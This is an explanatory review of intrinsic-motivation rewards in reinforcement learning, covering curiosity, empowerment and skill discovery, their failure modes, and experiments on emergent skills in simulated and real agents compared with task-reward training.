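The first visit to a state earns a reward of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The coin's reward soon shrinks because it has only two faces, but static keeps earning the full reward because each frame is a new state. Pathak and colleagues note that moving leaves cause the same problem.

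Counting also fails for camera images, which almost never repeat exactly. Some methods therefore reward the distance between the current state and the most similar one in memory. They need a good measure of distance and enough stored states to compare with. In Hou and colleagues' test with digits, a method of this kind kept giving higher rewards for the random transitions than for the predictable ones.

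Belikov describes a less obvious failure, caused by the common practice of rescaling rewards within each batch of experience. Suppose three episodes reach 10, 20 and 30 metres from anything familiar. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread gives them scores of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. If exploration later shrinks to 1, 2 and 3 metres, the scores are the same. The rescaled rewards still show the learner which episode was best, but not that exploration has almost stopped.

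### Empowerment: a reward for control

Empowerment measures an agent's control as the largest amount of information that its choice of action can carry to its next state:

E(s) = max over p(a) of [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large if many different next states are possible, and the second is small if each action has a predictable result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose among its actions.

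Suppose an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right, and a blocked move leaves it where it is. In the centre, its four moves lead to four different cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the top left corner, moving up and moving left both leave it in place, so there are only three possible results and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. To reach this maximum, it must choose the two blocked moves a third of the time in total. If it chose all four moves equally often, it would stay in place half the time and transmit only 1.5 bits. In the middle of an edge, its empowerment is also 2 bits, because staying in place counts as a fourth result.

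The maximum is hard to compute in larger worlds, so Belikov derives a reward from an inverse model q, which estimates the action from its result:

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's policy. If the agent moves at random in the centre, the inverse model can identify every move with certainty, so the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. In the corner, the reward for an open move is also 2 bits, but after a blocked move the model can only narrow the action down to two possibilities, so the reward is log₂ ½ − log₂ ¼ = 1 bit. The average reward in the corner is 1.5 bits, as before.

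An agent rewarded for empowerment is not drawn to the noisy television. The agent's actions do not affect the coin, so the coin contributes 0 bits, while the choice between pressing the lamp's button and leaving it alone contributes 1 bit if the lamp goes out again by itself. Empowerment does not fade with familiarity, however, so the lamp gives the same reward no matter how many times the agent has pressed the button.

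Belikov also shows how much empowerment depends on the time span. Suppose an agent makes two yes-or-no choices and then sees a 1 if they differed and a 0 if they matched. Neither choice has a visible effect by itself, so step-by-step empowerment is zero, but the two choices together control 1 bit. With continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, each doubling of the range can add another bit, without limit, so the agent learns to act ever more violently unless the designer restricts the range.

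### Skill discovery

Skill discovery applies a similar idea to whole patterns of behaviour. The best-known method is DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". With eight skills, it works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode the program picks a number z from 1 to 8 at random and gives it to the policy as an extra input.
2. The agent acts, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates from each state which number the program picked.
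3. The agent's reward is higher the more probability the discriminator gives to the right number.
4. The program trains the discriminator on the true numbers and repeats the process.

The reward is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the discriminator's estimate and p(z) is 1/8. At first the discriminator can do no better than 1/8, so the reward is 0. If it gives the right skill a probability of 1/2, the reward is log₂ ½ − log₂ ⅛ = 2 bits. If it is certain and right, the reward is 3 bits, which is the maximum. DIAYN also rewards randomness in the choice of actions, so that the skills have to differ in the states they reach and not merely in the movements they use.

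The 3-bit limit causes the method's typical failure, in which the agent learns skills that barely move it. An agent that starts in the middle of a round field could learn eight skills that take it to distant points on the edge. It could also learn eight skills that keep it within a step of the centre, each in a different slice of the field. If the discriminator can tell the slices apart, both sets of skills earn 3 bits, and the second is easier to learn. *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) describes such skills as "dithering in discriminable regions". Adding more skills may only make the slices thinner.

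Lintunen lists other difficulties. A discriminator may overfit to the random behaviour of untrained skills, which can lock in poor distinctions early on. Smoothing the discriminator helps, but makes the skills harder to tell apart. In a body with many joints, skills can also differ in trivial ways, such as how the agent waves an arm. Designers usually respond by choosing which features count, for example by showing the discriminator only the agent's position. VendiRL lets the user define what makes two skills similar. This gives more control over what the agent learns, but reintroduces some of the human guidance that skill discovery was meant to replace.

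### Keeping many futures open

The maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for the variety of paths it can take through its future. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues define the value of a state as

V(s) = expected sum of γᵗ × [ H(actions) + α × H(next states) ]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's choice of action is at step t. The second, weighted by α, measures how unpredictable the result of each action is.

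Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an agent can either stay in a narrow passage where it always has two possible moves, or walk down a corridor for three steps with no choice of move and then enter an open room with four. If every result is predictable, the passage is worth 1 bit per step, or 10 bits in total. The corridor is worth nothing for three steps and 2 bits per step afterwards, which comes to 0.9³ × 20, or about 14.6 bits, so the agent gives up variety for a while to have more later. A dead agent, or one with an empty battery, has only one possible "action" forever and gets no reward, so this reward favours food and safety even though neither is part of its definition.

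Each coin flip adds α bits to the reward, so the agent values the screen if α is 1 and is indifferent to it if α is 0. If α is negative, unpredictable results reduce the reward, which brings it close to empowerment. The paper acknowledges the paradox that, under its principle, the agent would never leave a giant roulette table with so many possible bets.

They prefer entropy partly for mathematical reasons. The entropy of a long path is the sum of the entropies of its parts, so standard reinforcement learning can optimise it one step at a time. Mutual information, which empowerment depends on, does not add up this way, as we saw with the two yes-or-no choices.

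### Why these rewards shift as the agent learns

Pressing the lamp's button gives the agent a prediction-error reward of 0.25 the first time and 0.0001 the 99th time, because the world model has improved, although nothing in the room has changed. Novelty rewards change with the visit counts, skill-discovery rewards with the discriminator, and occupancy rewards with the policy itself. For example, an action that the agent takes one time in eight contributes 3 bits of action entropy when it occurs, but only 1 bit once the agent takes it half the time. Empowerment is the exception because it depends only on the world and the available actions, but the agent's estimate of it still changes as the inverse model and the policy improve.

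A hungry agent can learn why the value of a meal changes, because its energy level is among its inputs. A curious agent usually can't see the thousands or millions of numbers inside its world model. Lintunen points out that the reward for the same action in the same state changes for reasons the agent can't observe. Its estimates of what actions are worth therefore lag behind, and it may keep returning to a place that no longer gives a reward. Schmidhuber argues that a good learner would have to predict the decline in reward, and that standard methods are not guaranteed to do so.

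Elmoznino and colleagues froze the model, which removes one source of change. But a frozen model can become inaccurate as the agent's behaviour changes, and they warn that training the model and the policy together might be unstable.

### Why some agents settle for a toy

Some agents stop exploring while their reward stays high. In his September 2026 analysis, Belikov calls this "camping on a toy". Suppose the grid contains a dial with 16 positions, and the agent can set it to any of them in one step. Standing at the dial gives 4 bits of empowerment, twice as much as the best open cell. An agent that maximises empowerment will walk to the dial and turn it at random forever.

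Empowerment rewards an agent for having many possible next states, which is different from visiting many states overall. An agent at a dial has many options at each step even though it visits only 16 states, while an agent that visits many states in the long run may have few options at each step. A notebook may be a less obvious toy than a dial. An agent can earn the maximum reward by filling it with random symbols, because the marks perfectly record its actions. Two agents that can exchange messages can also earn the maximum by sending each other meaningless signals and replying predictably.

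Some ways of estimating these rewards make the problem worse. To judge how much an action mattered, a program should compare its result with what other actions would have produced from the same starting point. Comparing it with the other results in the batch is easier, but then the part of the estimate that measures variety is the same for every episode. The agent can raise its reward only by being more predictable, so it may end up visiting a few states that are easy to predict.

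Belikov thinks that all information-based rewards have this problem and that it probably cannot be solved within the agent. This is convincing for empowerment and for information about hidden states, which never run out, but less so for learning progress, which ends once the agent has mastered the dial. The failures also differ enough for one reward to correct another. A bonus for distance from familiar states would push the eight skills out of the middle of the field, and counting visits would make the dial less rewarding each time the agent returned to it.

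His main remedy is to limit the agent's energy. Every action would use some, and a tired agent's movements would become weaker and less predictable. If exhaustion made every move completely random, empowerment in the centre of the grid would fall from 2 bits to 0. An agent that values control would then have a reason to find food, even without a reward for eating. Other agents could have a similar effect by disturbing the toy or competing for it, unless they were predictable or each had its own toy.

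Belikov proposes experiments to test this but does not report any results. The likely outcome also depends on where the food is. He describes the agent foraging, playing and returning to its base in a repeating cycle. Hunger can make the agent leave a dial, but it could still go back to the same one after every meal unless the reward for playing with it fades with familiarity.

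## What skills have curious agents acquired without a task?

Simulated agents with no reward except curiosity have learned to play video games, lift blocks, walk and balance on one foot. Many of these behaviours later disappeared as the agents became curious about other things. An agent's knowledge of the world can outlast the behaviours, so newer experiments test whether its world model helps it learn tasks later.

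Researchers use "emergent skill" for all of these results, but the phrase can mean three things:

- a behaviour that somebody saw during training, such as an arm lifting a block
- a behaviour that an engineer can call up again, by loading a saved policy or selecting a numbered skill
- a model of the world that speeds up later learning, even if the agent never lifted a block while exploring

An agent can have one of these without the others. A video of a robot sitting down, for instance, doesn't show that it could sit down again the next day.

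### Playing games without the score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on prediction-error curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. They used the game score only to measure results, and withheld the signal that a game had ended because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent rewarded equally for every step it stays alive will score well without curiosity.

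The curious agents avoided dying even though they had no task. Dying returns the agent to the game's opening scene, which it has seen so often that it can predict what happens next. Restarting therefore brings little reward. Breakout also becomes harder to predict as the remaining bricks form a more complicated pattern, so the agent broke bricks out of curiosity and scored points as a by-product.

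Curious agents that predicted features learned by an inverse model outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. Random play is a weak baseline, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent scored even lower. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once, instead of 128, reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In physics simulations, other agents learned to hit two balls with a paddle and to move a four-legged body in something like a walk.

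In two-player Pong, curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles. The score was not meaningful in this set-up, so the researchers measured how long each game lasted. Rallies grew longer until the game program reached a limit and began to cycle through random background colours, at which point the agents' play collapsed. The agents had learned to keep the ball in play, whereas a player rewarded for points would try to win the rally.

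Burda and colleagues suggest that pursuing curiosity often raises an agent's score because game designers arrange their games so that players keep meeting new things as they progress. An agent that looks for new things will therefore progress too. This explanation is convincing, and it limits how far the result extends, since warehouses and kitchens aren't designed this way.

Most of these results are behaviours seen during training. The exception is a test in which a Mario agent explored one level and then moved to another, still with only curiosity as its reward. It had a clear head start over a new agent when the second level looked like the first. When the second level had a night-time colour scheme, the agent benefited less, and agents that used random features did not benefit at all.

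### A humanoid that sat down and moved on

In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) studied how behaviour changes during long periods of curiosity-driven training. They trained two simulated robots for 100,000 episodes each, with prediction error as the reward. One was an arm with a three-fingered hand, which could reach two cubes in a bin with sloping walls. The other was a small humanoid with 20 joints. The table shows how behaviour changed in one example run of each.

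| Episodes, roughly | Arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,000 | Pushes both cubes around | Learns to stay upright |
| 15,000 | Prefers the red cube and starts to lift it | Stumbles forwards and backwards |
| 25,000–30,000 | Picks up a cube without help from the slopes | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
| 40,000 | Carries cubes out of the work area | Balances on one foot, catches itself when it falls backwards, sits down |
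| 55,000 | | Returns to walking, with quick turns and backward leaps |
| 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Returns to balancing, with bent knees and stretches |
| 80,000 | Starts to move both cubes at once | |

Curiosity only partly explains the humanoid's balance. An episode ended as soon as the robot was about to fall, and the curiosity reward was never negative, so staying upright gave the robot more steps in which to collect it. Burda and colleagues had removed this kind of hint from their games. Sitting down is better evidence for curiosity, because the robot could have kept the episode going just as well by standing.

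Neither robot kept its behaviours. Once lifting the cube had become predictable, for example, the arm moved on to less familiar behaviour, such as carrying it further. The new behaviour overwrote the old one because both depended on the same network. Groth and colleagues call this loss the "one crucial drawback" of curious exploration.

To remedy this, the researchers saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. They tested whether the copies were useful by training a new policy from scratch with a reward for lifting the red cube. During training, this policy could draw on five saved policies, picked at random from one stage of the curious run. Policies saved between episodes 10,000 and 30,000 helped about as much as extra hand-designed rewards for teaching the arm to reach for and move the cube.

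Saving policies therefore lets an engineer reuse a passing behaviour, and it speeds up later learning. But the researchers tried this with only one task, on the arm, and the saved policies had taken up to 30,000 episodes of curious exploration to produce. The right policy is also hard to find, because a full run leaves 1,000 unlabelled copies, and simple automatic tests for lifting or walking would miss behaviours such as balancing a cube on its corner.

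### Twenty-four drives in one kind of agent

Until recently, researchers usually tested different drives in different agents, so it was hard to know whether the drive or the rest of the design had caused the results. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, tested 24 intrinsic drives in the same agent, based on the DreamerV3 program. Nine reward curiosity, in forms such as prediction error, disagreement and learning progress. Four reward coverage, meaning visits to unfamiliar states. The other eleven reward control, through empowerment or skill discovery.

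The researchers also compared three ways of training the world model. In the first, the model compresses each observation and learns to reconstruct it. In the second, it learns to predict a compressed version of the next observation. In the third, it learns to match its internal state to a compressed version of the current observation.

The main test measures what the agent can do before it has practised a task:

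1. The agent explores, and only its drive influences where it goes. The program records the task reward at each step but does not let it affect the exploration or the world model.
2. A separate component uses those records to learn which situations earn task reward.
3. A task policy practises inside the world model, on imagined experience that this component scores.
4. The researchers run the task policy in the actual environment.

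If the policy walks, it learned to from a task reward, by practicing inside the world model. Curiosity-driven exploration provided the data used to train that model, which has to be accurate enough for the practice to work. The test therefore shows whether exploration produced a useful model, not whether the agent walked while exploring.

After a million steps of exploration, many drives matched a task-reward agent on 25 standard tasks that involve controlling a simulated body using readings from that body. The average covered only the middle half of the results, so a drive could score 100% and still fail on some tasks.

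The results were much weaker in Craftax, a faster version of the survival game Crafter, which the agents had to play from images. After five million steps, the best drive reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task reward, and many of the coverage and control drives did no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the structure of the game. Making a stone pickaxe, for example, requires gathering and crafting several things in the right order, which takes memory and long plans. Images alone don't explain the gap, because curiosity also worked well from images when the task was to control a walking figure.

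### Is curious data better than data from one task?

An agent that learns a task also gathers experience, and an engineer could use that experience for other tasks. Keller and colleagues therefore compared the two sources of data, using a simulated two-legged figure that can be rewarded for standing, walking or running. One agent gathered its data while learning to stand. Others explored the same environment for their own drives. The researchers then used each agent's world model to train policies for all three tasks in imagination, and calculated

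gain = 100 × (return from the curious agent's model − return from the standing agent's model) / return of an agent trained on the task itself

An agent trained to run scores about 553. If a curious agent's model produced a running policy that scored 300, and the standing agent's model produced one that scored 100, the gain would be 200/553, or about 36%.

Curiosity drives produced the largest average gains across walking and running, probably because an agent that has learned to stand seldom takes a stride, so its model has little information about strides. Drives for control did much worse when agents had to learn from images.

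This is good evidence that data collected by a curious agent is more reusable than data from a narrow task, but weaker evidence about tasks in general, because standing is the narrowest of the three tasks. An agent learning to run would also fall, stand and walk, so its data would be a stronger baseline.

Results were less consistent in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm explored and then faced several tasks. One curious agent's model was good enough to open a microwave every time. No drive produced a model good enough to open a hinged cabinet, and only one produced a model that had any success with the bottom burner of the stove, succeeding 20% of the time.

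### How much practice does a curious model save?

In a further test, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the recorded experience, replaced everything specific to a task, and trained the agent with a task reward. In Craftax, the best drive was Never Give Up, which multiplies two bonuses, one for situations unlike those earlier in the same episode and one for situations unlike any the agent has met before. After 500,000 steps of this training, the agent that had used this drive scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

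This reduction does not count the five million steps of exploration. With those included, the curious agent needed 5.5 million steps to learn a single task, compared with 3.1 million from scratch. If a second task benefited equally, the curious agent would need 6 million steps for both tasks, compared with 6.2 million without curiosity. Curiosity is therefore worthwhile only if an engineer reuses the model for at least two such tasks, or if practice on the task requires more resources per step than free exploration.

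The next table compares some of the drives after practice. Each figure is the agent's advantage over an agent that started from scratch, as a percentage of a task-reward agent's return. The researchers averaged each figure over nine combinations of environment, input and world model.

| Drive | Type | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from familiar states, using learned prototypes | Coverage | 25.8% |
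| Never Give Up | Curiosity | 23.8% |
| Random network distillation | Curiosity | 20.1% |
| Disagreement between models | Curiosity | 19.8% |
| Prediction error in the world model's own state | Curiosity | 17.7% |
| Prediction error in inverse-model features | Curiosity | 12.8% |
| Distance from familiar states, using a different learned representation | Coverage | −1.7% |

The simplest form of prediction error did better than the version with specially trained features. Keller and colleagues conclude that a good world model already provides most of the structure that curiosity needs.

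The researchers also rank curiosity as the strongest type of drive. On a scale from 0 to 100, based on each drive's rank in six tests, curiosity scored 83, coverage 65 and control 53. But each type's score is the average of its best four drives, and there were nine curiosity drives and only four coverage drives, so the method favours curiosity over coverage. The top row of the table is a coverage drive. Curiosity's lead over control is more secure, because there were eleven control drives.

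More practice in imagination was not always better. With the walking figure, it improved both the first attempt and later learning. In Craftax, raising the number of imagined training updates from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the first attempt but slowed later learning, and 500,000 updates made later learning much worse. The researchers think the world model represents familiar parts of the game well and the next steps poorly, so a policy trained in it for too long becomes committed to what the model already covers.

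### Comparing artificial drives with fruit flies

The drive that builds the best model may differ from the one animals use. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fruit fly with each of 20 intrinsic drives and compared the results with nine real flies. Ten times a second, the simulated fly chose one of seven ready-made actions: go forward, turn left or right, turn hard left or right, stop, or groom. The leg movements came from recordings of real flies, so the simulated fly did not have to learn to walk.

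The data on real flies came from Brezovec and colleagues (2023), who used a microscope to record each fly's brain as it walked in the dark on a floating ball. Activity in one small region weakly predicted whether the fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. Kutscher and colleagues put their simulated flies on a virtual ball, switched off sight and smell, and tried to predict turns in the same way, first from activity in the network and then from movement alone. Guessing would be right half the time.

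| | Prediction from brain or network activity | Prediction from movement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN (skill discovery) | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up (curiosity) | 65.4% | 66.3% |

DIAYN's turns were easier to predict than a fly's, but the ratio between the two figures was about 1.10 for both. Its simulated flies also differed from one another as much as the real ones did. One real fly turned left 140 times and right twice, while another turned left 27 times and right 543 times. Each DIAYN run used a single skill for half an hour, and the skills had similarly strong preferences for one direction. An untrained network given the same skill input did not show preferences this strong. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that a population of flies may cover more ground because each fly has its own fixed way of exploring.

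The evidence that DIAYN's network plans its turns is much weaker than the 82.1% figure suggests. The researchers pooled turns from all nine runs, so a program could predict many of them by recognising which skill was running. Readings from the simulated body, without the network's internal activity, predicted 79.1%. The figure for real flies may have a similar weakness, since the researchers also pooled turns from different flies, and several flies strongly preferred one side.

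Nine of the 20 drives produced simulated flies that never turned or turned only one way. This is a poor match for real flies, but the agents had trained in five-second episodes with sight and smell, and the test made them walk for half an hour without either. An agent rewarded for the task of finding the source of a smell also turned only one way. The researchers trained an agent on each drive only once, so another run might change the ranking of the drives.

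In the study, selecting a DIAYN skill in the trained network brings back that skill's style of turning, so an engineer can reproduce the behaviour on demand. The study did not test whether the skills help with later tasks. In Keller and colleagues' experiments, drives of this type were the weakest at building reusable models, so an agent that behaves like a fly is not necessarily useful to an engineer.

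### Curious robots outside simulation

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a four-legged robot directly on a laboratory floor, using five hours of real experience. Unlike a simulated robot, it could break when it fell and could not be run as 2,048 copies. A network compressed the robot's posture into two numbers, and the average of those numbers over time defined a skill. The program kept a collection of 4,096 examples, replacing similar ones with more varied ones. To call up a skill, an engineer gives the policy the two numbers.

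The collection was useful when the robot was damaged. After the researchers disabled joints or whole legs, the robot tried a few of its skills to find one that still worked. It did better than the alternatives in three of five kinds of damage. In one case it recovered within eight attempts.

This robot discovered its variety of gaits on its own, but it did have a task, since it earned reward for moving forward steadily. The researchers also defined which postures were safe and chose which body readings the network would compress. Grillotti and colleagues mention an earlier method, off-DADS, that found skills on real four-legged robots without any task reward.

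Another approach is to discover skills in simulation and then transfer them to a real robot. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) describes a method that let a simulated robot reach an 18.3% wider range of states, and transferred the skills to a real one. An engineer can call up these skills again too, although the method relies on some expert knowledge. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025), skill discovery helped a robot learn tasks that its designers had set. After training in simulation, the real robot leapt over a 46-centimetre gap, climbed a 25-centimetre platform and crawled under an obstacle 27 centimetres high. The robot can repeat these feats, but it learned which way of moving was useful from a task reward.

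Curiosity can also guide what a robot practises when people have already listed the skills. In *tinyDSM*, Kobelrausch, Miedler and Jantsch (2026) built a wheeled robot with a volume of 36 cubic centimetres, about the size of a large matchbox. Its memory holds a target for each possible skill and a map of which skills depend on others. The robot chooses what to work on according to novelty, progress and difficulty. Within 15 minutes it went from simple movements and turns to geometric patterns such as a square. It can repeat what it has learned, but this is not side-effect learning, because its designers specified the skills and left only their order to the robot.

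In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned to carry out actions that matched spoken feedback. Without curiosity, it eventually generalised about as well but took much longer, which is evidence that curiosity speeds up the learning of a given task. Midway through training, the curious robot often seemed to play instead of pursuing its assigned goals.

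Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, used simulated robot arms to test whether curiosity improves vision. An arm moved in front of a camera while a network learned to compress and reconstruct the images. When the arm was rewarded only for images that were hard to reconstruct, its network had a lower error than one trained on random movements. Adding a reward for movements with unpredictable results cut the error by a further 14.5%, or by 6.8% without a correction for large, violent movements, which stay hard to predict however often the arm makes them. The curious arms acquired a better visual model, as measured by the quality of its images, but the researchers did not measure how quickly an arm could then learn a task.

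## Do agents trained on a task reward learn the same things along the way?

Agents trained on a task reward often learn the same things, if the task requires them and the agent earns enough reward early on to start learning. Such agents have learned to build shelters, use tools and explore, although none of these directly earned them reward. But some tasks give an untrained agent so little reward that it learns nothing, and in several experiments agents did better at their designer's task when part of their reward came from something else. A task-reward agent may explore as much as a curious one, but it has a reason to do so only while exploring helps with the task.

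### The claim that reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that the abilities associated with intelligence can all arise from maximising a single reward. A squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Nobody has to reward these abilities separately, because a squirrel without them would go hungry. Silver and colleagues also think that the choice of reward may not matter much in a rich enough world. They imagine an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To keep its score rising, it might have to learn about tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help and set up a company.

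Their main practical example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It found new opening moves and learned to play safe when it was ahead. Programmers had previously tried to build such abilities one at a time and struggled to combine them.

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objected that its supporters offer consistency where they need evidence. Part of the claim is close to true by definition. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds at maximising reward, so if success requires an ability, a successful agent must have it. This doesn't show that an agent that starts out knowing nothing will ever become successful, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience it would need. *Scalar reward is not enough*,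 a published reply, instead disputes that a single number can represent everything an agent should pursue.

The writer Gwern Branwen applies the same reasoning to curiosity in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. On this view, an agent will learn to be curious only where curiosity increases its reward. Its world must be too unpredictable to memorise, but not so unpredictable that new knowledge is useless. The agent must also be able to remember what it finds, act on it, and live long enough to gain more from it than it lost by exploring. A kitten has to play because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, whereas engineers can copy a trained network into every new robot and let a fleet of robots share its experience. Each robot could even follow one fixed hypothesis until it succeeded or broke down, so the fleet would explore without any of its robots being curious.

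The AI safety researcher Nate Soares distinguishes behaving curiously from valuing curiosity. An agent with difficult goals will probably need to notice surprises and investigate them, as a curious person does. But it could do so only because it has worked out that the knowledge will be useful, without valuing knowledge for its own sake. Similarly, a robot sent to fetch coffee might avoid a truck because a wrecked robot can't deliver coffee, without fearing death.

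### Shelters and ramps in hide-and-seek

The best-known evidence that agents can learn complicated skills from a simple task comes from hide-and-seek. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes training two teams of simulated agents to play the game among walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the opposite. For the first 96 of 240 steps, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could drag objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

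| Episodes, roughly | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders push boxes together and lock them to make a shelter |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelter |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
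| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

Each strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve. The researchers had expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps away, so the box-riding surprised them. Box-riding worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box and holding it.

The agent in Crafter also built shelters, but it was rewarded for maintaining homeostasis, whereas the hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight. The most likely explanation is that walls were useful in both worlds, which supports Silver and colleagues' view that quite different rewards can teach the same ability.

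Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the same physical world with novelty rewards and no game. When the program counted only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved the boxes a lot and learned to navigate. When it also counted details such as rotation and speed, they moved the boxes much less. Random network distillation did slightly better than counting when the agents observed everything. A designer using these rewards therefore has to choose which details matter, a choice that was unnecessary in hide-and-seek because the boxes were useful in the game.

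This comparison favours the task reward, but movement is a rough measure of skill. The players also had opponents who kept setting them new problems, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a task reward from that of competition.

Baker and colleagues then compared how well the players learned five new tasks against agents that had first explored for novelty and agents that started from scratch. The players learned faster and scored higher on three tasks: returning to a starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seekers at keeping track of boxes behind a wall. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though they had built shelters in the game. The researchers suspect that the players' building skill was too entangled with the rest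 of the game to reuse.

### Exploring for the sake of the score

Exploring can help an agent even if its only goal is a high score. Suppose it can pull one of two slot machines ten times. The familiar machine always pays 0.5. The unfamiliar one has a 40% chance of always paying 1 and a 60% chance of never paying, so a single pull pays only 0.4 on average. But if the agent tries the unfamiliar machine first and then keeps to whichever is better, it earns 10 if that machine pays and 4.5 if it doesn't. That averages 6.7, compared with 5 if it only uses the familiar machine.

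This works only if the machines stay the same, the agent remembers the result, and it takes later pulls into account. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed these as the general conditions for exploration to emerge from reward alone: a recurring structure in the world, memory, and a long horizon. They tested these conditions by adapting a small language model, Llama 3.2, to choose actions based on a record of its earlier actions, observations and rewards, with no exploration bonus.

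One task was choosing between three slot machines. The other was Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole and earns more for arriving sooner. The machines or the grid stayed the same for a number of episodes and then changed. The table gives the agent's score, where 0 is random play and 1 is play by an agent that already knows the best choices.

| Condition | Slot machines | Frozen Lake |
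|---|---|---|
| All three conditions present | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| World changes after 3 episodes on average | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| World changes after every episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Memory cut to a sixteenth | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Only the current episode's reward counts | About the same as with all three | 0.41 |

On the slot machines, the agent outscored Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which reached 0.61. When Rentschler and Roberts cut the agent's memory further, to one thirty-second of the original, its score on the machines fell to about zero as well.

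The results support the idea that exploration depends on memory and recurring structure. If the world changes after every episode, nothing the agent discovers can help it in the next one, and even Thompson sampling scored about zero. But the score measures exploration only indirectly. A low score shows that exploring was useless, but the agent may still have explored.

The long horizon mattered less than Rentschler and Roberts expected. With the slot machines, the agent explored even when training ignored all later episodes. They suggest that its estimates of each machine's value varied almost at random while it had little experience, which led it to try different machines, and that the estimates settled as evidence built up. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling, after Thompson sampling, which makes a random guess at each machine's value and picks the machine with the highest guess. They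 present this explanation as a hypothesis, without a theoretical proof. The mechanism seems to work less well in Frozen Lake, where the agent has to plan a route.

The experiment is also limited because the agent did not gather its own training data. Rentschler and Roberts generated the data by choosing actions at random, and they gave the agent some random experience before each test. The agent learned when exploring is worthwhile, but it never had to find its first rewards by itself.

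### Do capable agents need a world model?

In the curiosity experiments, the most lasting thing agents learned was often a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must also have learned one, however it was trained.

Their theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal as an input, such as "go to the lift, then open the door". The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals the agent has to achieve in order. If the failure rate, δ, is 0.2, the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 80% of the best possible chance. The agent must always make the same choice in the same circumstances and see the complete state of its world. The world must have a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, at least two possible actions, and rules that don't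 change.

Under these assumptions, an observer can work out how the world behaves from the agent's choices alone. Suppose the office robot must turn left or right and then push a stiff door 100 times. If it turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most 60 times. If it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than 60 times. A competent robot will choose the direction that is more likely to succeed. The observer can repeat the test with other cut-offs to find where the robot changes direction. If it does so at about 70, the door opens about 70% of the time.

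If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the observer's estimate is wrong by no more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a result with a probability of one half and goals of depth 51, a perfect agent's behaviour reveals the probability to within 0.1. If the agent achieves goals only a quarter as often as a perfect one, the limit on the error rises to 0.2, but goals of depth 201 bring it back to 0.1. So even an unreliable agent must contain a good model if its goals are deep enough. Rare events are an exception, because for a probability of 0.01, the limit at depth 51 is about 0.02 even for a perfect agent, which is twice the probability itself.

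An agent with only immediate goals needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal concerns the next state, an observer can't learn anything about the probabilities, even from a perfect agent's choices. They tested their procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't strictly apply, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

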